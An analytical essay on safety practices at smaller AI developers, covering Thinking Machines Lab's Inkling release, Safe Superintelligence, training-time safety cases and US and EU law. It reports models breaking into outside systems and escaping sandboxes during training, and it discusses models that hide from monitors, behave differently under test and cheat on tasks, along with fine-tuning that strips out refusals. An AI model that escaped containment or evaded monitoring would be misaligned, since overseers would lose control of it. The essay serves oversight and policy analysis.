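Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on July 15, 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token, and anyone can download the weights. The company admitted in its launch post, *Inkling* (2026), that stronger open and closed models were available. It presented Inkling as a good base for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. The company's revenue comes from Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune models on the company's computers.

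Thinking Machines Lab published the fullest account of the safety assessment, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, about two weeks after the launch. It covers Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small.

The company began with its own tests. Some measured the models' knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. In others, the company asked the models for harmful content directly or gave them tools they could misuse. It also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The harmless prompts matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

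Few of the results are public. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) has 21 capability scores and three safety scores. The safety scores come from two public benchmarks, FORTRESS and StrongREJECT. FORTRESS includes adversarial prompts, designed to get dangerous help out of a model, and harmless ones. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Weights | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
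|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | Open | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

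*Scores published by Thinking Machines Lab in July 2026.*

Inkling had the best adversarial score of the six open models on its card. But MiniMax M2.7, an open model that appears only in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), scored 86.3%. Inkling also did much better than Kimi K2.5, although the company used Kimi-generated data in the final phase of Inkling's training. This suggests that the company's own safety training had some effect.

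The StrongREJECT scores are less informative because every model did well. GLM-5.2 scored 98.5%, yet it refused none of the hacking and dangerous biology tasks in SaferAI's tests. Inkling's 98.6% is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse such tasks.

The company published no scores for hacking or for chemical and biological weapons. It reported only that the results were in line with those of other open models, without naming the tests. Large developers also leave a lot out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared model reports with STREAM, a list of 23 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. For one biology test, OpenAI's report on its o3 model met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, some only partly, though it did name the test. A developer may have good reasons to keep dangerous questions secret, but these rarely apply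 to the name of a test or the model's overall score.

### Four outside testers

Thinking Machines Lab gave four organizations access to Inkling before its release.

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Violations of the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including suicide, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
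| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

Outside testing gave the company access to specialists it might have struggled to hire, and to people who had not spent months building the model. The company reported that the testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open models allowed. It also reported that where the testers examined safeguards, they didn't find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those models'. It didn't say which tester reached which conclusion.

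The company did disclose one weakness. Inkling sometimes goes along with harmful requests if the user presents them as role-play or asks indirectly. The company recommends that developers add a separate filter, such as Llama Guard. A business can use such a filter to protect its chatbot from abusive customers, but a criminal running a private copy of Inkling has no reason to install it.

None of the four testers appears to have published its own report on Inkling. FAR.AI has published findings on another developer's model, disclosing in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that it had bypassed all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards and that OpenAI was able to fix the problem before release.

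Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a public web page with entries up to July 2026, summarizes its assessments of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but has no entry for Inkling. Some entries are awkward for the developers. Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, meaning the model often recognized when it was being tested. Apollo also declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A developer could truthfully announce that Apollo had worked on such a model without mentioning the caveat.

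Outside testing only partly separated the builders from the checkers, because Thinking Machines Lab chose the testers, summarized their findings and decided what to do about them. It remained responsible for that decision, as TeGenero did after hiring Parexel.

### Removing the refusals

An open model's refusals are easy to train away. Thinking Machines Lab cites research showing that they can depend on a single direction in the model's internal activity and on the first few tokens of an answer.

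The company therefore fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. It ran these versions through its weapons and hacking tests and compared the results with those of other open models. The modified versions gave no new help on these tasks.

This was probably the most useful part of the assessment. A model can do badly on a biology test because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to answer, and for a model with open weights, a low score is reassuring only if the model lacks the knowledge.

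But training a model to comply isn't the same as training it to be good at causing harm. OpenAI, which Thinking Machines Lab credits with the method, also trained its own open models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking when it tested them in 2025. Thinking Machines Lab describes only the training for compliance. A criminal group could add specialist documents or better tools, so the results are a minimum estimate of what Inkling could do if misused.

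Fine-tuning also takes less skill than it used to. For the launch, the company asked Inkling to fine-tune itself to never use the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training job, ran it on Tinker and tested the result.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for the full model, which needs about two terabytes of graphics memory, or 16 Nvidia H200 chips. But Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes a compressed version that is 86% smaller, though less accurate. It also describes a ready-made setup for Inkling-Small at $22 an hour, or $528 a day.

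### Why the release rule suits a follower

Thinking Machines Lab decided to publish the weights because it concluded that this was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models posed. Researchers call this added risk "marginal risk."

The rule makes sense for a company behind the leaders. GLM-5.2 was already available when Inkling came out, and it scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, compared with Inkling's 63.8%. A criminal who wanted help with hacking had little reason to switch to Inkling. Withholding it would have deprived legitimate users of a useful model while protecting almost nobody.

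The rule is also practical for a small team. Running the same tests on Inkling and a few rivals is much easier than estimating how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe, which is extremely hard even for a large company.

Comparison with the best open model stops working for a company whose own model is ahead. Suppose the best open model can complete 40% of the steps in a cyberattack and the company's new model can complete 60%. The test shows that the new model adds risk, but not whether the extra 20 percentage points are acceptable. The company then has to estimate the actual harm, which the comparison had let it avoid. If it treats any increase as material, it can never publish a model that is better at hacking than the best open one. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

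A stronger closed model doesn't solve the leader's problem, because its owner can watch for misuse and cut people off. Thinking Machines Lab was therefore right to compare Inkling with open models when deciding whether to release it. Meta used a similar rule to release a coding model with open weights. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the model posed no additional frontier risks "beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem". That standard is looser than Thinking Machines Lab's if the ecosystem includes closed models.

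### How followers can raise the risk together

The total risk can rise even if every follower applies the rule honestly, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If developers can't detect a 5% increase in risk, or don't consider it material, then 20 releases that each raise it by 5% would all pass, and the risk would reach about 2.7 times its original level (1.05²⁰).

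Risk can also rise when the new models are no more capable than the old ones. Suppose ten models each refuse 90% of harmful requests, and their failures are independent. Someone who tries the same request on all ten has a 65% chance of getting an answer from at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 10% for a single model. Real models share many weaknesses, so the true increase would be smaller. It would mostly help people who don't know how to remove refusals themselves.

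The rule also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. Once Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2, other companies could release equally dangerous models and correctly conclude that they had added little risk.

Developers could limit this drift by comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model on a particular date, or by setting an absolute limit. A small company that did this alone would lose users to its rivals and prevent little harm, so the limit would need to apply to the rivals too.

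Defining "material" would also help. Thinking Machines Lab hasn't done so, and larger companies are not much clearer. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that all the developers it reviewed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them.

### Opening a model in stages

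Thinking Machines Lab's main proposal for stronger models is to widen access gradually. Trusted defenders could use a model first, to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Approved security teams could then fine-tune it, and approved researchers could study its weights. The public would get access through the company's servers before anyone could download the model.

At each stage, the company would review the evidence before going further, and it might never publish the weights. As long as it kept them private, it could monitor use and withdraw access. Tinker is a useful intermediate step because customers can fine-tune a model without getting a copy of its weights. The company accepts that this allows more misuse than only letting people send prompts.

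The company skipped these public stages with Inkling, releasing its weights and its Tinker version on the same day. It was more cautious with Inkling-Small. It announced the model on July 15 but held back the weights until it had finished testing, and published them on July 30.

The next model, Inkling 2 Small, followed the staged approach more closely. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (November 5, 2026) announced that the model was available on Tinker and that the company intended to publish the weights the following week, once outside testing was complete. Tinker customers could therefore use the model before outside testing was finished. Opening access this way is much safer than publishing the weights first, because the company could still withdraw it.

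A week is a short time to learn from the public, though. If serious misuse came to light once a month on average, a one-week stage would have only about a one in five chance of catching any. Announcing the timing in advance also makes a delay more embarrassing if the testers find a problem.

These decisions matter more as the models improve. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave the new model 31 points on its general index, 18 more than Inkling-Small. Publishing the weights would make it the highest-scoring open model from outside China. Thinking Machines Lab could still apply its follower's rule because stronger Chinese models were already available, but its models had much less room to improve before the rule stopped being useful.

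### What would stop a release?

Thinking Machines Lab has not disclosed how long the outside testers had, how much it paid them or whether their contracts let them publish their findings. The length of testing is especially important because a tester with two days can easily miss a flaw that takes a week to find. The company also hasn't explained who made the final decision on Inkling or whether any tester could have delayed the release.

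Thinking Machines Lab does have some written procedures. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains how outsiders can report security flaws and when the company will treat their research as authorized. But in its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), a form for the EU, the company said it had not signed the Code of Practice.

In July, the company promised a more detailed framework covering its tests, the criteria for wider access and the conditions that would stop a release. The framework doesn't seem to have appeared by November 5, when the company still cited the July post for its approach to Inkling 2 Small.

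The most important missing part is a stop condition: like OceanGate's Stockton Rush, Thinking Machines Lab has not named a result that would make it stop. It has been far more careful than OceanGate, and it has held back weights while testing continued. But the public has no way of knowing whether the company would have to stop if FAR.AI found a serious problem the day before a release.

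## Safe Superintelligence: about fifty people, billions of dollars and no released model

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has never announced a release, so it has never had to decide whether to stop one. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI says on its website that its only goal and only planned product is "a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost any task. Gross left for Meta a year after the founding, after Meta reportedly tried to buy the company, and Sutskever became chief executive.

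SSI raised $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025, the latter at a $32 billion valuation. In July 2026, it announced a "substantial" investment from Nvidia. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that neither company disclosed the sum. Bloomberg and the Financial Times put it at $5 billion, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), which brings the total to about $8 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* gives a total of $7 billion, but Sutskever said in November 2025 that SSI had already raised $3 billion, so the higher figure fits better.

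SSI's headcount is also uncertain. Most estimates are around 50, though only 33 people on LinkedIn listed SSI as their employer in July 2026.

Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said the company would launch its first model in August 2026, but by October it had released no model, product or paper. FutureSearch then gave it an 8% chance of releasing or announcing anything before the end of the year. SSI says, however, that its research is now worth scaling up and that Nvidia's money will let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Its largest training runs are therefore probably still to come.

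### The case for having nothing to sell

SSI claims that its business model keeps safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies with products have to join a "rat race", which forces difficult trade-offs. He said they also spend much of their computing on serving customers and much of their staff's time on product features, so a lab without products can put more of its budget into research.

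This argument has some force. Unlike OceanGate, which owed dives to its customers, SSI can halt its work without letting down a single one.

SSI does have investors, though. When it was founded, Hetzner (2024) noted that it hadn't explained how they would earn a return. A commenter on a forum post from the same time, *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc*, wondered whether the founders objected only to short-term pressure and intended to profit immensely later. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer would reveal itself. According to Globes, some investors were thought by August 2026 to be pressing for progress toward a product.

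SSI may face most of its commercial pressure at once, when it first has something valuable to sell, whereas a company that releases a model every few months faces that pressure gradually. If SSI sticks to its original plan, that will also be when its model is most powerful.

Patel also objected that a lab that shows nobody its work can't learn from failures other people notice. He said airplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever accepted much of this. Asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he said "maybe", and he now puts more weight on deploying AI gradually and in advance. He said even the direct route would end in a gradual release.

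Learning from use works best when failures are frequent and limited. It is a poor way to discover a fault that might cause a catastrophe the first time it appears. Independent testers can also examine a model that isn't for sale, so SSI could get outside criticism without entering the market. It hasn't said whether it has allowed such testing.

### What outsiders can't check

SSI's website long held little more than a short mission statement and a link for job applicants, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how capable its best model is, how well SSI protects the weights, whether a model has misbehaved in testing or who could stop a training run. SSI promises to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but hasn't explained how it would measure whether safety is ahead.

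It doesn't appear to have published a safety framework either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and both internal and external oversight among the common elements of such frameworks.

None of this shows whether SSI is careful or careless, because either kind of lab would look the same if it published nothing. SSI may have excellent safeguards, and secrecy makes its research harder to copy. Arcee published almost nothing about safety, but anyone who doubts its models can download one and test it.

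Nvidia is the only outsider known to have looked closely at SSI's work. 智东西 reports that Nvidia had deep access to the confidential research before it invested. Nvidia was deciding whether to put billions of dollars into the company and supply its computers, so it had more reason to ask whether the research would work than whether the training was safe.

### How an unreleased model can cause harm

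SSI's models could cause harm before the company releases any. In July 2026, OpenAI models, including an unreleased one more powerful than anything the company was selling, broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, according to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*. The following month, Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources into safety. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

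The way developers train agents can lead to accidents like these. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. To learn programming or office work it needs tools, so the developer lets it practice in a sandbox, a set of computers cut off from everything else. A model that is good at getting around obstacles may also try to get out of the sandbox. OpenAI found that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

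Theft of a model's weights is another danger, especially because an early version may not have learned to refuse harmful requests. SSI has relied mainly on Google's chips and will now use Nvidia's. If another company runs those chips, some of its staff may also be able to access the weights.

The lab's staff can also spread a problem by using a model that hasn't been properly tested for tasks such as writing code, producing training data or grading another model's answers. If the model has learned a bad behavior, such as cheating on tests, its successor can learn it too. OpenAI therefore wants developers to be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). A very small team may depend on its models more than a large one does, as Mirendil's researcher did.

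OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already covers some of these dangers. It requires safeguards "irrespective of deployment plans" if a model in development reaches "Critical", its highest risk threshold. A rule like this would apply to SSI even though it has no product. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after a model called Astra came close to the Critical level in hacking.

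### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to the decision to deploy a system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, recommends structured safety documentation earlier, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This timing suits a lab like SSI, which has no launch date and so might otherwise put off making a safety case for years.

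The developer has to argue that training won't teach the model to misbehave, that a model which misbehaves anyway can't get out, and that somebody will notice and stop it if it does. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out what OpenAI expects as support for each claim:

- On training, people and software review the data, and agents look for badly designed tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The developer also tracks whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.
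- On containment, there are several layers of protection around the sandbox and the computers beneath it, and testers keep attacking them to find weaknesses. The developer keeps records of everything its agents do, in a form nobody can alter.
- On monitoring, the system must catch nearly all known kinds of misbehavior. Each serious alert has a deadline, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert in time.

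These layers are not fully independent, because a model that can tell when it is being observed might both behave well in tests and hide from the monitor. The first and last claims could then fail together. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

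SSI might have to redo its safety case often, because earlier test results would become outdated if its model's weights kept changing. Sutskever told Patel that he imagines a superintelligence that would learn jobs very quickly after deployment, like a new employee. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant quoted by Globes, warned that constant learning could change such a model in unexpected ways.

### Stopping a run

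OpenAI described its newer controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. It now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects the model reaching the internet. A central system can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The halt system takes only 35 seconds, measured from when somebody gives the order. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to see an alert, understand it and decide, the halt system accounts for less than 4% of the delay. If the alert arrives at 2 a.m. and everyone is asleep, the delay could be six hours. Automatic pauses are therefore especially valuable to a small lab, which can leave a suspicious run paused until morning and lose only computing time.

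A central system is also useful because large labs run many jobs at once, and a misbehaving model may be running in several of them. Staff can't halt a job they have forgotten about. With fifty people and one main project, SSI should find it easier to keep a complete list of its jobs.

### What a lab of fifty could manage

OpenAI has thousands of employees, but many of its measures don't need them.

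| What the lab needs | Measures |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Training without internet access, automatic pauses, a central halt command, records nobody can alter, encrypted weights, approval by two people for sensitive actions |
| Dedicated staff around the clock | Answering serious alerts, deciding when to halt a run, responding to newly discovered security flaws |
| People independent of the project | A written challenge to the safety case, power to veto a run, audits, investigation of serious incidents |

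*Measures from OpenAI's published guidance, grouped by what a lab of about fifty people would need.*

Configuration still takes skilled work, because an agent that trains offline needs local copies of its software and imitation websites to practice on. But once engineers have built these, the protection works without anyone watching.

Simple limits can also help against theft. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the lab lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the computers that hold them, copying the weights over the network would take 200 days. Compressing the model as heavily as Hugging Face compressed Inkling would cut that to 28 days, which still leaves time to notice. The limit would not stop an employee with physical access and a hard drive. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that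 OpenAI recommends encrypting unreleased weights. Encryption protects stored copies, but the computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

Settings also work only if the people who can change them resist loosening them. A researcher whose run has stopped three times for false alarms will want to raise the threshold. Stockton Rush could do the same with OceanGate's hull sensors. Requiring a second person's approval helps if that person isn't also waiting for results from the run.

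Round-the-clock monitoring would take a bigger share of the staff. Keeping one person on duty at all hours would occupy about a tenth of SSI's employees, allowing for holidays, and one person may not be enough. If agents completed a million practice tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, checking the false alarms at five minutes each would take 83 hours a day, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. Another AI model could sort the alerts first, but then the lab would have to check that model's mistakes too.

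SSI could manage with fewer people if it accepted more interruptions. Engineers could take turns on call at night, and uncertain alerts could pause the training run by default. This would be a good test of SSI's claim to be free of commercial pressure, because a lab with no launch date can lose a night's training without missing a deadline. The automatic pause would stop being a safeguard if engineers started acknowledging alerts without reading them.

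Independent review is harder for SSI because almost everyone there works toward the same goal. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a second person writes a report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. The research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. In a lab of fifty, one person could easily hold two of those three roles, and the chief executive could be one of the reviewers.

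OpenAI's reviewers aren't fully independent either, since they are senior managers judging their own company's run. Its guidelines therefore also open the safety case to internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, and give auditors enough access to verify it. OpenAI also wants developers to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents and to notify anyone affected as soon as possible. SSI has no users who would notice if it hid an incident.

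SSI let Nvidia examine its research before Nvidia invested, so the risk of leaks need not rule out outside safety reviewers. Two or three scientists with no stake in the company could review its safety case under similar confidentiality terms. SSI could publish their names and their power to halt a training run without revealing how its models work.

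## What the law asks of small developers

None of the American state laws on advanced AI would require SSI to appoint such reviewers. The laws in California, New York and Illinois reserve their most extensive duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and SSI has nothing to sell. The European Union's AI Act has no such threshold, but it mainly applies once a developer offers a model in the EU.

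A small team's legal duties therefore depend mostly on how much computing it used, how much it earns and what it has signed.

| Rule | Trigger | What a developer with little revenue owes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, duties for "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, unless the developer shows that the model trails the leaders | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
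| EU Code of Practice | Signature | A detailed way of meeting the EU duties |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | A basic report at release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | A basic report at release and incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | The same as in California, with a shorter deadline for incidents |
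| White House accord | Signature | Nothing, unless it signs |

### Working out the training compute

A developer can estimate its training compute by multiplying the model's active parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

For Arcee's Trinity Large, this gives 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 13% of the EU's threshold and 1.3% of the three states' threshold.

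If all 400 billion of Trinity Large's parameters had been active for every token, training would have taken about 4.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or four times the EU's threshold. That is about thirty times as much computing as Arcee used, and the model would probably have been more capable, so Arcee didn't choose its design just to avoid the law. Still, nobody can tell from a model's total size whether a compute threshold covers it.

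Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling has 41 billion active parameters. It would reach the EU's threshold if trained on about 41 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Trinity Large was trained on, and the states' threshold at about 407 trillion.

Few small teams could reach 10²⁶ operations now. Arcee finished its training run in 33 days on 2,048 GPUs. At the same speed, those GPUs would need about eight months to reach 10²⁵ and almost seven years to reach 10²⁶. A very small team with billions of dollars could use twenty times as many chips and reach 10²⁶ in about four months.

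The simple formula leaves out the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which all three states count. A lab that trains agents on millions of practice tasks therefore has to add that computing to its total.

The thresholds also don't cover some cheap ways to get a strong model. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a developer can distill a large model, training a smaller one to imitate it, for a fraction of the original cost. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the legislature removed that provision in March 2026.

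Small teams can also start from another developer's model. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is less clear whether fine-tuning a model makes a team a frontier developer, but California's definition refers to the computing that the person "has used, or intends to use". A team that downloaded a very large model and spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning it to stop refusing requests would therefore probably have no obligations under California's law.

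### The EU's lower threshold

The EU's threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is a tenth of the states'. The law presumes that a model trained with more compute than this poses systemic risk, the EU's term for the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. A developer can rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

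This option suits a company like Thinking Machines Lab, which has already published results showing that Inkling trails the leading models. But the developer has to produce the evidence, so a small team that hasn't run comparable tests can't easily use the option.

Small companies also get some allowances under the EU's Code of Practice, but The App Association, a trade group for software companies, complained in 2025 that those in the third draft had little substance. The draft called for model evaluations as rigorous as work in leading scientific journals. A small company without the money or expertise could do less only if it notified the EU's AI Office and negotiated an alternative. The draft had no examples of acceptable alternatives, and no templates or simpler requirements for small companies.

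The complaint about uncertainty is fair, because a company of thirty people may have no lawyer to negotiate with a regulator. But the evaluation standard was in the safety and security section, which matters only to developers of the most advanced models. Few members of a trade association for app makers will ever train one. A negotiated plan could work better than a template for the few small teams that might, because their models and risks differ. Templates would help more with the basic documentation that every developer of a general-purpose model must provide.

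It's also debatable which companies deserve the allowances. Under the EU's usual definition, a small or medium-sized company has fewer than 250 staff and either modest turnover or a modest balance sheet. SSI has about fifty staff and no known sales, so it could probably qualify despite having raised about $8 billion.

### What changes at $500 million

The three state laws use nearly the same definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or who starts a training run meant to exceed that. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

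The laws also apply to companies based outside these states. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated there, even in part. Illinois's governor signed the latest of the three laws in July, and state lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

| Duty | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
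| Safety framework | None | Write one, publish it and follow it |
| Report at release | Basic facts about the model | Also risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days in California, or 72 hours in New York and Illinois | The same |
| Risks from using models inside the company | None | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
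| Independent audit | None | Every year in Illinois, from 2028 |
| Staff who raise concerns | No retaliation, in California and Illinois | Also an anonymous channel inside the company |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

*Duties of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Illinois's framework requirement also starts in 2028.*

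A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to carry out parts of only three of the ten duties of safety practice: documentation, incident reporting and protected channels for concerns. It doesn't have to test its model for dangerous capabilities, protect the weights or give anyone the authority to stop a release. The FAA, by contrast, kept most of the duties for small aircraft operators but let them use simpler methods.

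The law requires little documentation from small developers. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists seven items for a small developer's report: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A model card with these facts is enough, so Arcee could comply with a card that had no safety scores if the law applied to it.

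California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But companies far behind the frontier are unlikely to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, so the compute threshold already excludes most of them. The revenue threshold mainly helps companies with little revenue that have trained a very large model. The legislature recognized that smaller companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk in the future and that this might require another law.

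### Incidents and whistleblowers

Small frontier developers have to report serious incidents as quickly as large developers do. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Under California's law and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe, which the laws define as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Criminals could therefore steal a small team's weights, and these laws would not require the team to report the theft until it caused such harm.

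The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A small team that does no monitoring is unlikely to notice such deception.

The California law's whistleblower protections may be its most useful part for people at a small company. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues and make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. The legal fight with OceanGate wore David Lochridge down, so quick relief and help with fees could matter a lot.

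But these rules cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a team of thirty has given nobody that job, an engineer who spots a problem may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and New York's act has no whistleblower section.

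### No fines for small developers

In California and New York, the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large developers. The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* had the same limit in the version the state Senate passed before the bill became law. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident or lied about catastrophic risk would break these laws but face no fine under them.

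The fines don't threaten large companies much either. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York's law originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but the legislature cut both by 90%.

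John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), compares the three laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That seems right for large developers, which have to publish a framework and can be fined for ignoring it. The argument is weaker for the rules on small developers, since the public learns little about safety from a report with no risk information.

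*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy. But if only large companies have to submit their risk assessments, the state will learn very little about how well small teams manage the same risks.

### A rich lab without revenue

The revenue test can greatly understate a company's resources, as it does for SSI. If SSI used its tenfold increase in computing to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, it would become a frontier developer as soon as the run began. But investors' money isn't revenue, and Nvidia's sales would count only if the two companies were affiliates, meaning that one controlled the other or the same owner controlled both.

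SSI would therefore not have to produce a safety framework or summaries of the risks from using its models internally, although most of its danger comes from internal use. It would not have to produce a release report until it deployed a model, and giving a model to outside testers doesn't count as deployment. It would have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California would also forbid it from retaliating against covered employees.

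The test also uses the previous year's revenue. If SSI released its first model in January 2027 and earned $2 billion by December, it would still avoid the duties of a large developer until 2028, when customers would already have used the model for a year.

New York's original law would probably have treated SSI as a large developer once it trained models at this scale. The law defined large developers by their computing rather than their revenue, and the Center for Data Innovation notes that it included a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. The March 2026 amendments replaced this definition with California's revenue test, a change that most benefited companies with fifty staff and huge computing budgets.

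California has a chance to fix this. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, with the aim of making the "large" category fit "well-resourced" frontier developers. A test based on either revenue or spending on computing would cover SSI without adding duties for Arcee, but the legislature would have to change the law to adopt it.

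### The White House accord

Large companies have made further promises that small teams don't have to match. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the White House published deadlines for the commitments in December.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
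|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
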